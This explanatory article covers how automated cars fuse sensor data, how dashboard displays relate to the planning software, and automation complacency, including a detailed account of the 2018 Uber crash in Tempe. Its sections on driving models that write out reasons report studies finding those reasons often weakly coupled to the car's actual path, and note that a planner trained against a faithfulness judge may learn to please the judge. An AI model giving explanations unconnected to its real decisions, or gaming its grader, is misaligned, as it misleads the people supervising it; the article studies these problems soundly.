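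The embeddings exist because a list of objects leaves out too much. In early systems, a programmer decided what to record about each vehicle, perhaps its type, its speed and whether a turn signal was on. Dmitri Dolgov, Waymo's co-chief executive, told Understanding AI that no one can list all the variables a good driver needs. The learned numbers in a pedestrian's embedding might capture the position of the head and limbs, though Understanding AI inferred this from an earlier Waymo paper and the company has not confirmed it. So even Waymo's own list of objects omits some of what its planner uses. If a car's model produces no such list, developers have to train an extra output just to display the traffic.

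### What gets lost and what the car gains

Four kinds of information that could help an overseer tend to disappear along the way.

- Disagreement between sensors: some networks do calculate how far to rely on each sensor. But *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving* (2026) objects that each does so inside its own architecture, so the result is only as general as that network. The paper derives its reliability estimates outside any one detector, where people can inspect them before use.
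- Rejected detections: if the minimum score is 40 per cent, a cyclist who scores 35 leaves the same empty road in the environment model as no cyclist at all. Safety checks can also remove evidence. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) describes a monitor that compares several perception models by majority and excludes inconsistent results from fusion.
- Rival classifications: a detector may give an object a 45 per cent chance of being a cyclist and a 40 per cent chance of being a pedestrian, but the object list may record only "cyclist". The label can affect the predicted path, and it can be unstable, as in the 2018 Uber crash, where the software kept changing its classification of the pedestrian.
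- The age of the data: a cyclist who has been hidden behind the van for half a second may look the same in the object list as one whom a camera detected a moment ago, although the position of the hidden cyclist is now a guess.

The rejected detections matter most to a supervising driver, whose hardest task is to notice what is missing from the picture. When a cyclist is missing, the system sometimes had evidence of the cyclist and discarded it. A faint mark at that spot could direct the driver's eyes there.

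But the same filtering makes the car drivable. Most of what it removes is noise, and a car that braked for every weak detection would endanger the traffic behind it. The planner also needs a single figure for the distance ahead, because "50 metres or 38" would be hard to use except by assuming the shorter distance every time.

Fusion also supplies information that no single sensor has. Radar measures distance well but direction less well, and a camera does the reverse, so combining them gives both an object's distance and its direction. Tracking objects over time adds information that is missing from the current sensor readings. In 2021, Waymo gave the example of a car that disappears behind a slow lorry on a motorway, which its software can keep track of before attempting to merge.

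### Removing a type of sensor

Tesla's cars drive with cameras alone, while Waymo's also use lidar and radar, partly so that they can still perceive their surroundings when a camera's view is limited. The choice of sensors affects how well a car detects objects and how many ways it has to find a mistake.

*Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving* notes that detectors using only one type of sensor have improved so much that camera and lidar models now overlap in performance, and that fusion does not always help. Extra sensors can even make a system fragile. *LiteFusion* (2025) reports that when BEVFusion, a well-known camera and lidar model, received no lidar points, its score on a standard measure of detection quality fell from 71.4 to 7.1 per cent, far below that of models designed for cameras alone. The cameras were still working, but the network had come to depend on both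 sensors.

Training can reduce this dependence. *MambaFusion* (2026) randomly withheld sensors during training, with a probability of 15 per cent. Its model kept 79.7 per cent of its score on the same measure without lidar and 87.9 per cent without cameras. The two models differ in other ways, so training may not account for the whole gap between them. Still, the results show that a second type of sensor provides a backup only if developers have prepared the software to work without the first. They are little evidence against cars designed from the start to use cameras without lidar.

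The loss of cross-checks is harder to make up for. With three types of sensor, software can sometimes reject a faulty one by majority vote. With two, it can detect a conflict but may be unable to identify the faulty sensor, and with one, it cannot detect a conflict at all. In the van example, a car with only a camera would report 38 metres with a standard deviation of 3 metres, with no indication that a radar would have measured 50. Majority voting can also fail when fog impairs cameras and lidar together, because they can outvote a radar that is correct.

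A camera-only car can still check its cameras for problems. Where their views overlap, the software can compare them, and it can compare each new image with a prediction based on earlier ones. It can also look for signs that a lens is dirty or blinded, as Tesla's degradation detection does. These checks work best against faults that affect one camera or appear suddenly. They work less well when darkness or low sun affects several cameras at once, or when fog thickens too gradually for the change between images to stand out.

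The supervising driver is then the main independent check. But at night or in fog, the driver's eyes have much the same limits as the cameras, and the car has no radar or lidar measurements to display instead.

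## What displays show of the system's reasoning and whether it matches what controls the car

The software in an automated car works in stages (detection, prediction and planning), and a display can draw on any of them. Some displays show values that the software then uses to steer the car. Others can look the same on screen but show the output of a separate network, which can differ from the output of the network that steers.

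### Where each kind of display gets its content

Annotated camera video is the display closest to the raw sensor data. A detector supplies a box around each object it finds, or a segmentation network colours every pixel by category, such as road, vehicle or pedestrian. If the software misses a cyclist, the video still shows the cyclist without a box, so a viewer can see the mistake. However, the car may not react to an object that has a box, because the system may drop the detection during matching or tracking.

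An animated view of the street is generated from the system's list of objects. It places an icon from a fixed set at each object's estimated position and leaves out anything not on the list. In January 2025, a Tesla driver waiting at a railway crossing posted a video of the car's screen, which showed a passing train first as lorries and then as a row of hugely stretched cars that flickered in and out, according to Futurism's *Video Shows Tesla Self-Driving System Mistaking Train* (2025). The driver could not tell from the screen whether the detector had no category for trains or Tesla had not made an icon for one.

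Predicted paths come from the next stage. The displays in *Multi-Session User Experience Assessments of Computationally Optimized Automated Vehicle Functionality Visualizations* (Colley, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) included a symbol for each pedestrian's intention and a line for each other vehicle's probable path. A single line can hide another likely outcome. If the predictor gives the cyclist behind the van a 60 per cent chance of swerving out and a 40 per cent chance of stopping, the line shows only the swerve.

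The planned path comes from the planner, and the car's steering and brakes follow it, so no other display is closer to what the car will do. Tesla's 2022 release notes, reproduced in Not Tesla App's *2022.45.10 Official Tesla Release Notes*, describe several versions of this display. Short texts announced the next manoeuvre, chevrons along the path changed in opacity and speed to show how hard the car would slow, and a solid line marked where it would stop. A planned path gives no reasons, but it can still expose a mistake. If the chevrons do not appear when the cyclist looks over one shoulder, the driver can see that the car is not planning to slow down.

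Uncertainty can come from sources including the detector's confidence score, the tracker's standard deviation and the spread of the predicted paths. Colley and colleagues describe earlier displays that showed uncertainty with a simple human-like symbol, abstract bars or coloured markings over the road. They cite the objection that an abstract symbol may not show where the uncertainty comes from. It can also fail to show a problem at all. In the earlier van example, a bar based on the fused standard deviation would not have moved, however far apart the radar and camera estimates were.

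A heat map colours the parts of a camera image that most influenced an output. The software computes the map separately, for example by covering one patch of the image at a time and measuring how far the planned path shifts. The planner never uses the map. A bright patch over a cyclist shows that those pixels mattered, but not whether the network treated them as a cyclist or as the edge of a van.

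Sentences giving reasons come from a language model, which may be part of the driving model or entirely separate from it.

Designers also choose how much of this to show, often by asking people what they like. Colley and colleagues had an algorithm adjust 16 settings, such as whether to show pedestrians' intentions and how transparent to make the colouring, according to participants' ratings of trust, perceived safety, mental effort, acceptance and appearance. None of these ratings measures whether a display matches the software. A display designed this way could leave out the car's predictions because people found them tiring.

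### What drivers and passengers see now

Many cars with driver assistance show only the lane markings and the vehicle ahead. Tesla's older display drew surrounding vehicles, people and traffic cones as grey figures on a plain road. Waymo passengers see an animated street with nearby road users and the car's intended path.

Waymo also has a roof display for people outside the car. *Incorporating Explanations into Human-Machine Interfaces for Trust and Situation Awareness* (Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel, 2024) describes how it shows pedestrians that the car is yielding to them and shows drivers behind that people are crossing in front. The second signal amounts to a reason for stopping, although it is a single symbol.

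### Three ways a display can relate to the driving decision

Faithfulness is how closely a displayed reason or picture matches the computation that controls the vehicle. It differs from plausibility, which is how convincing the display is to a person. A display can be plausible but unfaithful, and someone who sees only the screen will not notice.

The most faithful display shows a variable that the planner uses. If the planner works from a list of objects and the screen draws the same list, a cyclist missing from the screen is also missing from the planner's input. Even then, the display can differ from the list, because a designer may leave out distant objects or smooth the movement of icons to stop them jittering. As the previous section described, Waymo's planner also uses learned numbers that no list of objects contains, so a display of the list would be accurate but incomplete.

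A parallel output comes from a network, or a branch of one, that developers train alongside the planner. This network or branch and the planner start from the same processed camera data, but the planner does not use the displayed result. End-to-end models need this kind of output to display any objects.

An explanation produced afterwards has the weakest connection to what controls the car. Atakishiyev and colleagues showed LLaVA, a general image-and-text model, five traffic scenes from a collection of recorded drives and asked it why the car was doing what it did. It answered ordinary questions correctly. When they asked misleading questions, such as why a car was turning left when it was turning right, it accepted the false premise and gave wrong explanations. Five scenes are too few to estimate an error rate. More importantly, human drivers had made the decisions in those recordings. LLaVA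 had no access to their thoughts and still produced good explanations, so a good explanation need not be based on how the decision was made.

A driver who checks the screen for missing objects needs to know whether it shows what the planner detects or a parallel output. Suppose a car encounters 100,000 cyclists and its planner misses 100 of them. A perfect readout of the planner would omit exactly those 100, while a parallel display might omit 1,000.

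- If the planner and the display lose cyclists for the same reason, the planner's 100 are all among the display's 1,000. One in ten omissions on the screen then points to a real danger.
- If they lose cyclists independently, only about one of the 1,000 omissions does. Of the 100 cyclists that the planner misses, 99 appear on the screen as normal.

A real parallel output probably falls between these cases, because the two networks share some of their processing. The amount they share affects how much a driver should trust the screen.

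### Tesla's Reality View

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) software requires a supervising driver. On 21 November 2026 Tesla began sending version 15 to a first group of customers, and its chief executive, Elon Musk, announced a wide release for December. Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026) reproduces the release notes, which contain two entries on the display. One describes "Tesla Augmented Reality", a single end-to-end picture that replaces all the "explicit model signals" and needs less computing power. The other describes "Tesla Reality View", a generated video from a virtual camera above the car, which lets the driver "see and control what FSD is planning to do". The two entries appear to describe the same feature. The notes do not define "explicit model signals", but the phrase probably refers to the separate outputs for vehicles, lanes and signs that the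 older display used to draw its icons.

Musk explained the design in posts on X, and Teslarati's *Tesla FSD v15's 'Reality View' has one complaint* (2026) describes how it works. An encoder turns the camera images into features 18 times a second. A model with about 3 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training) turns these features into driving actions, and a separate model with about 1 billion parameters turns the same features into the picture. This second model is a diffusion model, which adds random noise to the previous picture and then removes the noise, guided by the features, to produce the new one. According to Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15* (2026), Musk called the result "real-time AI video generation" and stressed that it doesn't use a game engine, the software that draws three-dimensional scenes from a list of objects.

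Reality View is therefore a parallel output that the driving model does not need. techAU's *Tesla FSD V15 is rolling out with new Reality View* independently supports this, reporting that Tesla's driverless taxis had already been running version 15 for months with the older display.

The picture is some evidence about the plan because both models use the same encoder. If the encoder has lost the cyclist, neither model can recover them from the current features, and the cyclist will probably be missing from both the picture and the plan. An empty patch of road on the screen would then be a real warning. But the two models can still differ if the encoder has kept the cyclist. DonanımHaber's *Tesla, otomobillerinde 1 milyar parametreli yapay zeka modeli çalıştırıyor* notes that the car may have detected an object that does not appear on the screen. The more dangerous case is the reverse, in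 which the picture model may draw a cyclist clearly while the driving model gives that cyclist too little weight.

The video also contains things that no camera recorded. The viewpoint above the car shows the roofs of lorries and the far sides of parked vehicles, so the model has to fill in plausible surfaces. Teslarati's reviewer found the trees, grass and buildings strikingly realistic but could tell from the road signs that the video was generated. Although invented roof panels do no harm, the video could mislead the driver if it showed an invented stretch of empty lane behind the van, where the cyclist is hidden.

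Jalopnik's *Tesla Wants You To Watch Its 'Reality View'* (2026) criticises Tesla for replacing a display of the software's actual data with an AI-generated picture, and reports that even Tesla owners are confused about which objects the car has detected. The criticism of the new display is fair, but the article probably overstates how well the old one showed what controlled the car. FSD moved to end-to-end networks with version 12, according to techAU, so the old icons were probably also produced alongside the driving commands rather than used to generate them.

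Still, an icon gives a definite indication that an object of a certain type is in a certain place, and a driver can compare that with the road. A realistic video gives no such indication for any particular object. One owner, whose post Jalopnik reproduces, took a chain-link fence and power lines on the screen as proof that FSD can see them. Their appearance shows only that the encoder's features contained enough information for the picture model to draw them. The video's one advantage over icons is that it can depict things for which Tesla never made an icon, such as a train or a mattress.

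Tesla's Reality Mode also lags behind the road. Teslarati puts the delay at a fraction of a second, and TechRadar's *Tesla drivers hail new 'Reality Mode' update* puts it at about one second. Part of the delay may arise because the model produces eight images at a time for playback at 36 a second, so each batch lasts 0.22 seconds. The model also spreads the work over four cycles, which take 0.22 seconds in total if a cycle is one reading of the encoder. Musk said Tesla could cut the delay by roughly 35 per cent by feeding newer features into the later steps. At 15 metres a second, a one-second delay puts the picture 15 metres behind the car, and the improvement would reduce this to about 10 metres.

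Arrows on top of the video mark the turns that FSD plans to make, and pins mark where it plans to park. techAU's writer welcomed them because he finds it hard to work out what the car is about to do. The release notes do not specify whether the software draws these markers from the planner's output or the picture model generates them with everything else. They may well be a direct readout of the plan, which would make them the most faithful part of the display. The release notes also give no figure for how often the picture conflicts with the driving model.

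### Driving models that write out their reasons

A vision-language-action (VLA) model takes in camera images, writes text about the scene and outputs a path for the car. NVIDIA's Alpamayo models, for example, write a sentence of cause and effect, such as "Nudge left due to the stopped truck blocking the right side", before producing the path. Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, presented the latest version, Alpamayo 2 Super, as part of a set of tools for building cars that can "explain decisions, earn trust", according to Verdict's *Nvidia rolls out 32bn-parameter Alpamayo 2 Super for robotaxis*.

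NVIDIA describes Alpamayo 2 Super as having a reasoning part with 32 billion parameters and an "Action Expert" with 2 billion, which converts the reasoning part's internal representation into a path. That representation includes information from the cameras and the car's recent motion, so even though the sentence comes before the path, the Action Expert could produce a good path while making little use of the sentence.

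*Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of such models, notes that in some designs the text and the path come from the same visual features, but the path does not depend on the text. It adds that long written reasoning is too slow for driving in real time. Developers can train a smaller, faster model to imitate a large one, which is one of the uses NVIDIA proposes for Alpamayo 2 Super. According to the survey, the faster model may keep the improvement in driving but lose the link between reasons and actions.

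Standard scores do not establish whether a model's written reasons match what controls the car. NVIDIA reports that the best of six proposed paths differs from the recorded drive by 0.911 metres on average over 6.4 seconds, and that the written reasons score 0.433 on a reasoning benchmark. Each score measures only one output, so a model could do well on both even if its reasons were unrelated to its paths.

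### Answers without images

Before testing whether a model's stated reasons affect the car's path, researchers can test whether those reasons depend on the road scene. *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2025) does this with a benchmark called DriveBench. The study put 20,498 questions about driving scenes to 12 vision-language models, which answer questions about images. The models received clear images, images degraded in one of 15 ways (such as by fog, a dirty lens or a failed camera) or completely black images. Another language model, GPT-3.5, scored the answers and explanations out of 100.

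Some models did almost as well without visual input as with it. The table shows results for three of them on questions about what other road users will do (prediction) and what the car should do (planning).

| | Prediction, clear image | Prediction, black image | Planning, clear image | Planning, black image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 51.3 | 49.1 | 75.8 | 73.2 |
| Qwen2-VL (72 billion parameters) | 49.4 | 5.6 | 61.3 | 53.4 |
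| DriveLM, trained for driving | 44.3 | 4.7 | 68.7 | 65.2 |

GPT-4o kept more than 95 per cent of its score on both prediction and planning without images. The other two models failed at prediction without images but lost little at planning, probably because advice such as keeping a safe distance suits nearly any scene. On multiple-choice questions about how objects were moving, GPT-4o was right 59.0 per cent of the time with clear images and 59.5 per cent with black ones. People were right 93.3 per cent of the time with clear images.

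The models could guess answers in two ways. Xie and colleagues drew their questions from data in which "going straight" was the right answer to 78.6 per cent of the questions about the car's own behaviour. They rebalanced the answers for DriveBench, but the questions still named the camera and the position of an object in its image, which is often enough to guess how the object is moving.

Damaged images had little effect on most models, while people's scores on behaviour questions fell from 69.5 to 54.1. People who cannot see the road get worse at describing it, but they usually know why. The models' answers rarely mentioned the damage unless the question did. When it did, LLaVA-NeXT's accuracy fell by about 20 points, partly because models then answered that they could not determine how an object was moving from such an image. Such answers would be more useful to a supervising driver, even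 though they lower measured accuracy. This suggests that a car with written explanations needs a separate check for camera faults that can flag unreliable images to the language model.

DriveBench is limited as evidence about cars because most of the models it tested were general-purpose and the test did not involve controlling a vehicle. Xie and colleagues also favoured questions that GPT-4o could interpret correctly, and models have improved greatly since. The results are most relevant to explanations that a separate model produces afterwards. Such a model could keep describing the road fluently after a camera had failed.

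### Changing the reasons and changing the scene

A more direct test of faithfulness is to change a model's reasons and measure whether its path changes too. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) did this with four driving models in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*. Two were earlier versions of Alpamayo, R1 and 1.5. The other two were AutoVLA and ORION, a research model that the Chinese carmaker Xiaomi developed with university researchers.

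Manalu and colleagues let each model write its reasons, then edited them and had the model produce a new path from the same images. In one edit, they deleted the reasons. In another, they had a language model rewrite the decision, for example by changing "left" to "right" throughout a sentence about passing a truck. Any change of wording might move the path a little, so they also measured the effect of a paraphrase and subtracted it. For comparison, they measured how far the path moved when they blanked the cameras instead. The figures below are average distances between the old and new paths, in metres.

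| | Reasons deleted | Decision rewritten | Cameras blanked | Rewriting as a share of blanking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 0.67 | 0.26 | 2.58 | 10% |
| ORION | 0.18 | −0.02 | 2.41 | About 0 |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.22 | 0.48 | 3.24 | 15% |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 0.01 | 0.64 | 3.28 | 19% |

For AutoVLA and ORION, the presence of some text mattered more than its meaning, since filling the space with dots changed their paths more than telling them to do something else. ORION's planner receives a list of numbers from the language model rather than the written text, which helps explain this. Only Alpamayo-1.5 responded clearly to every change of meaning, though ORION's figures come from a different set of scenes.

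Manalu and colleagues conclude that reasons and actions are weakly coupled, but this depends partly on their comparison with blanking every camera, which is about the most drastic change one can make. For Alpamayo-1.5, rewriting the decision moved the end of the path by an average of 2.1 metres more than a paraphrase did, which is more than the width of most cars. A good planner also ought to ignore some changes to the text, such as a false claim that the road is clear when the cameras show a pedestrian. Ignoring false reasons is good for safety, even though it makes the text a poorer account of why the car acts.

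*Drive the Thoughts* (2026) used another test, VLADriveBench, to assess ORION and two Alpamayo models in a driving simulator. It found that Alpamayo-1.5's reasons shape its actions, while ORION's have no effect. The two studies rank the models in the same order, though this one seems more favourable to Alpamayo. VLADriveBench compared the stated and actual changes in speed, whereas Manalu and colleagues looked closely at left and right, where Alpamayo did badly.

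When Alpamayo-1.5's unedited text described a move to one side, the path ended on that side in 71 of 155 scenes, about the rate expected by chance. For Alpamayo-R1, it was 59 of 121. AutoVLA's path matched its text in 187 of 202 scenes on one dataset and 66 of 74 on the other. The comparison may be unfair to Alpamayo because it used only the path's endpoint. A car that nudges left around a stopped truck and then returns to its lane may finish on either side of where it started.

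AutoVLA's text correctly predicts the car's direction about nine times out of ten, yet changing the text has little effect on the path. One likely explanation is that AutoVLA also receives a driving instruction, which shapes both the text and the path. The text can still help a supervising driver who wants to know what the car will do next, even if it doesn't control the car. It is less useful for finding out why the car is doing something, because the stated reason could be wrong even when the direction is right.

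Manalu and colleagues also used image-editing software to remove the object that a model had given as its reason, such as a stopped truck, from the camera images, along with its shadow and reflections. They did this for 425 combinations of model and object across the two Alpamayo models and AutoVLA. In every case they evaluated, the new text no longer mentioned the missing object. This is an encouraging contrast with DriveBench, since it shows that these newer models' reasons depend on what is in the images. However, the paths did not always change with the text. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5's text changed from nudging right to nudging left, but its path stayed almost the same.

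### Knowing what matters on the road

Even a faithful reason is of little use if the model has misunderstood the scene. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can tell which objects affect the car. Its 7,285 questions distinguish objects that affect the car now, such as a green light, from those that could soon affect it, such as a pedestrian beside a crossing, and those that are merely visible, such as a van parked out of the way. The benchmark also includes 1,000 paths that the car should take if the scene were different, for instance if the light turned red.

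The best of 13 models answered 70.6 per cent of the questions correctly, and four did worse than random guessing, which would score about 46 per cent (83 per cent of the questions have two possible answers and the rest have four). Training general-purpose models for driving lowered their scores by 2 to 34 percentage points. Across the models, answering well had no statistical link to planning good paths. When the researchers described a change to the scene, most models either overreacted or kept to roughly the same path.

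Thirteen models are a small sample for judging a correlation, and the reference paths came from software rather than real driving. An AI model drafted the cause-and-effect descriptions on which the questions were based, although people reviewed every description and corrected 46 per cent of them. The results suggest that developers cannot treat good driving as evidence of good explanations, or good explanations as evidence of good driving, and have to test each separately.

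### Making reasons and actions agree

Developers can train directly for faithfulness. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) describes a planner trained on about 100,000 driving scenarios and rewarded for accurate paths and for reasons that a second model, Pinocchio, rated as faithful. The planner may learn to give reasons that Pinocchio rates highly instead of learning to act on its reasons. The researchers therefore measured the result with a separate test based on Google's Gemini model, which reduces this risk but does not remove it.

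*Drive the Thoughts* proposes checking each written reason against the path that accompanies it while the car is driving. A display could use this check to hide or flag a sentence about moving left when the path goes right. The check would not catch a mistake that the text and the path share. If the model has missed the cyclist beside the van, it may write that nothing ahead needs attention and plan to drive straight on, and the check would find no mismatch.

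## Why people stop paying attention to automation that rarely fails

Drivers become less likely to check a display against the road as automation becomes more reliable, because it is hard to concentrate when little happens and they learn from experience that they rarely need to check.

### How attention fades

The British psychologist Norman Mackworth studied lapses of attention for the Royal Air Force, whose radar operators were missing submarines. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), he had people watch a pointer move around a blank clock face, one step a second, for two hours. They had to press a key whenever the pointer jumped two steps. They missed about 16 per cent of the double jumps in the first half-hour, about 26 per cent in the second, and only slightly more after that. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement. The double jumps came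 12 times every half-hour, far more often than a supervising driver would normally encounter a dangerous error.

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed that designers of automated factories and aircraft automate jobs because they consider people unreliable, then leave people to monitor the automation and do whatever could not be automated. Operators' skills fade without practice, yet they have to take over when something unusual has gone wrong. Bainbridge also pointed out that if a computer makes decisions faster than a person, or from more information, the person cannot check its reasoning as it happens and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. The same is true of a driver supervising sensor fusion.

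Complacency means checking automation less often than its actual failures warrant. Unlike the vigilance decrement, it can occur in someone who is wide awake and working hard on something else. In a 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, volunteers flew a simulated aircraft while an automated system monitored the engines. They missed more of the system's failures when its reliability was constant than when it varied. When monitoring the engines was their only task, they caught failures well in both cases. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, concluded that complacency affects experts as well as novices and that practice or instructions alone do not prevent it.

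Endsley calls the overall problem the automation conundrum. More reliable automation makes people less vigilant and less aware of what the system is doing, so they are less able to step in when it fails. Saghafian and colleagues propose transparency as a solution, but they also write, in summarizing Endsley's model, that people may pay less attention to information about the automation itself.

### What a driver learns from rare failures

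Suppose a car with a supervising driver makes one dangerous mistake every 2,000 kilometres, and its owner drives 40 kilometres a day. The owner has to step in about once every 50 days. Now suppose an update makes such mistakes 25 times rarer. Teslarati reports that Tesla claims this improvement in "critical intervention rate" in its release notes for FSD version 15. The owner would then have to step in about once every 1,250 days, or three and a half years.

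At that rate, 96 per cent of new owners would complete their first 100 trips without the car making a dangerous mistake. Owners who watched the road throughout would usually have the same experience as those who looked at a phone throughout. If a driver checked on the car every five seconds at an average of 50 km/h, only one check in 720,000 would coincide with the start of a mistake, so almost all the effort of checking would make no difference.

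The crash rate depends on how often the car makes a mistake and on the share of mistakes the driver misses, so better automation does not always lead to more crashes. The figures below are invented to show how the two factors interact.

| | Distance between mistakes | Share the driver misses | Distance between crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original car | 2,000 km | 5% | 40,000 km |
| Mistakes 5 times rarer | 10,000 km | 50% | 20,000 km |
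| Mistakes 25 times rarer | 50,000 km | 50% | 100,000 km |

The fivefold improvement doubles the number of crashes because the driver misses ten times as large a share of the car's mistakes. With the 25-fold improvement, even a driver who missed every mistake would crash less often than the driver of the original car. The dangerous stage is therefore when the car is reliable enough that drivers stop watching but still needs them to catch its mistakes.

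### More automation and poorer recovery

Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014), in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, combined the results of 18 experiments to test whether this trade-off is general. With more automation, people performed better and had less work as long as the system functioned. When it failed, they performed worse and had lower situation awareness. The harm was most likely when the automation selected actions as well as analysing information.

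Eighteen experiments are not many, and most used simplified laboratory tasks rather than driving. They could also understate the problem, because participants met failures within a session or two, whereas a car owner may wait years for one. A system that only presents information falls on the safer side of the boundary they found, but a car that steers and brakes itself falls on the other side, even with a display added.

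### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's automated-driving division struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a modified Volvo with one operator in the driver's seat. The road was dry and lit by street lights, and it had no crosswalk where she was crossing. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the crash from the car's data and cameras.

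The radar first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was about 107 metres away and travelling at 71 km/h. The software tracked her from then on but never classified her as a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other (unknown object) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
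| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Every time the classification changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions and treated it as new. Those positions would have shown an object moving steadily across the road. Without them, the software predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in the left lane would travel along that lane and that an unknown object would stay where it was. It also was not designed to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, although operators told the NTSB that they routinely encountered them.

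At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around Herzberg to the right. By 1.2 seconds that was no longer possible, and avoiding her would have required braking harder than the system's limit of 7 metres per second squared. The software then began what Uber called action suppression, a one-second delay before any emergency braking. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber added the delay because the system was still in development and the company worried that false alarms would cause violent and unnecessary manoeuvres. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take control.

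However, the software did not alert the operator until the delay ended, 0.2 seconds before the impact. Even then, the car planned only a gradual slowdown, because Uber had programmed it to brake hard only when that would prevent a collision, not when it would only make one less severe. The operator turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 63 km/h, and braked 0.7 seconds afterwards.

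The Volvo had its own collision warning and automatic brakes, but Uber had disabled them during automated driving because their radar could interfere with Uber's and the car had no way to decide between conflicting brake commands. Volvo simulated the crash with 20 variations in how Herzberg walked. The warning would have sounded 2.5 seconds before impact, and the brakes would have come on 1.4 seconds before. The car missed her in 17 of the variations and hit her at less than 16 km/h in the other three. Volvo assumed that its sensors worked perfectly, so the results are probably somewhat optimistic, but a separate track test by the British organisation Thatcham Research also found that the standard car avoided a dummy or slowed a great deal before hitting it.

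### Where the operator was looking

The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, had placed her phone low in the centre console before setting off. Her account streamed a television programme for the whole trip. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34 per cent of the time looking down towards the console, once for 26.5 seconds on the same stretch of road where the crash later happened. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times. Her last glance down began six seconds before impact and lasted about five. She told investigators she had been using the tablet Uber provided for logging events, but its records showed no interaction at that time.

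Uber had put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to record anything unusual on a laptop. In the autumn of 2017, about five months before the crash, it replaced the laptop with a simpler tablet and removed the second person, which allowed it to run more cars. The remaining operator had both jobs and sometimes had to look away from the road to log an event. A second person could also have spotted the hazard or noticed that a colleague was looking at a phone.

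The work was repetitive. Vasquez had completed the route 73 times in automated mode, and Uber's fleet had driven it about 50,000 times. Uber banned phones and had a camera facing the operator, but supervisors rarely checked the recordings. In the about ten months to February 2018, they found that 18 operators had broken the phone rule, and they retrained nine and dismissed nine. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's recordings before the crash. She had received an award for her overall performance in the last quarter of 2017.

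The tablet showed the route and the car's movement. If it had also shown what the software detected, the label on Herzberg would have changed repeatedly for more than four seconds. But Vasquez was looking below the tablet, and on a system still in development, unstable labels may have been too common to cause concern. A sound would have been more likely to get her attention. About 19 minutes earlier, when the system sounded an alert that it was disengaging, she took control within three seconds.

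### Who took the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" by analogy with the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) argues that the human in an automated system can absorb the blame for a failure, even if that person had little control over what happened, and so protect the technology and its maker.

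Only the operator, Vasquez, faced criminal charges. An Arizona prosecutor decided in 2019 that there was no basis for charging Uber, and a grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. Her lawyers argued that she had only been listening to the programme and was checking work messages on another phone. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation.

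The NTSB, which does not determine legal liability, spread responsibility more widely. It found that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road because her phone distracted her. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and failure to deal with complacency as contributing factors. It also listed Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

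The claim that Vasquez had little control is more debatable. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond. The view was clear, and the brakes and steering worked. In a later night-time test, a police officer driving the same car at 8 km/h could see a colleague in similar dark clothing from 194 metres away, although the officer was moving slowly and knew what to look for. Vasquez had also set up her phone before the trip, so her inattention was more than the gradual loss of concentration that Mackworth measured.

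But that calculation compares her with an attentive operator, and Uber had made attentiveness less likely by leaving one person alone at night on a familiar loop, with two jobs and almost no supervision. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's automatic braking, which could have served as a backup, and its software didn't warn the operator when it recognised an emergency. Vasquez could have prevented the crash in the final seconds, but Uber had much more control over whether anyone would be watching by then. Elish's idea therefore fits how the courts distributed punishment better than it fits the last six seconds before the crash.

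After the crash, Uber put a second person back in its cars, kept the Volvo's brakes active and ended action suppression. It also changed its software to keep an object's earlier positions when the object's classification changed. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, the revised software started braking more than four seconds before the original impact. These changes suggest that much of the risk lay in decisions only the company could make.

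Courts sometimes hold the manufacturer partly responsible for a crash. According to Digital Trends (2026), a Florida jury in 2025 found the driver mostly responsible and Tesla 33 per cent responsible for a 2019 crash involving Autopilot, Tesla's older driver-assistance system. A federal judge upheld the verdict in February 2026.

### Ordinary drivers and partial automation

Vasquez was a paid operator on a test route, but studies of ordinary drivers have found a similar loss of attention. For *Disengagement from Driving When Using Automation During a 4-Week Field Trial*, Reagan, Teoh and colleagues (2021) recorded 20 volunteers using partly automated cars on their normal journeys. Ten of them drove a Volvo that could keep itself in the centre of its lane. After a month, they were more than twice as likely as at the start to take both hands off the wheel or turn to something else while using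 that system. The group was small, but the change suggests that they became less attentive as they grew used to the system.

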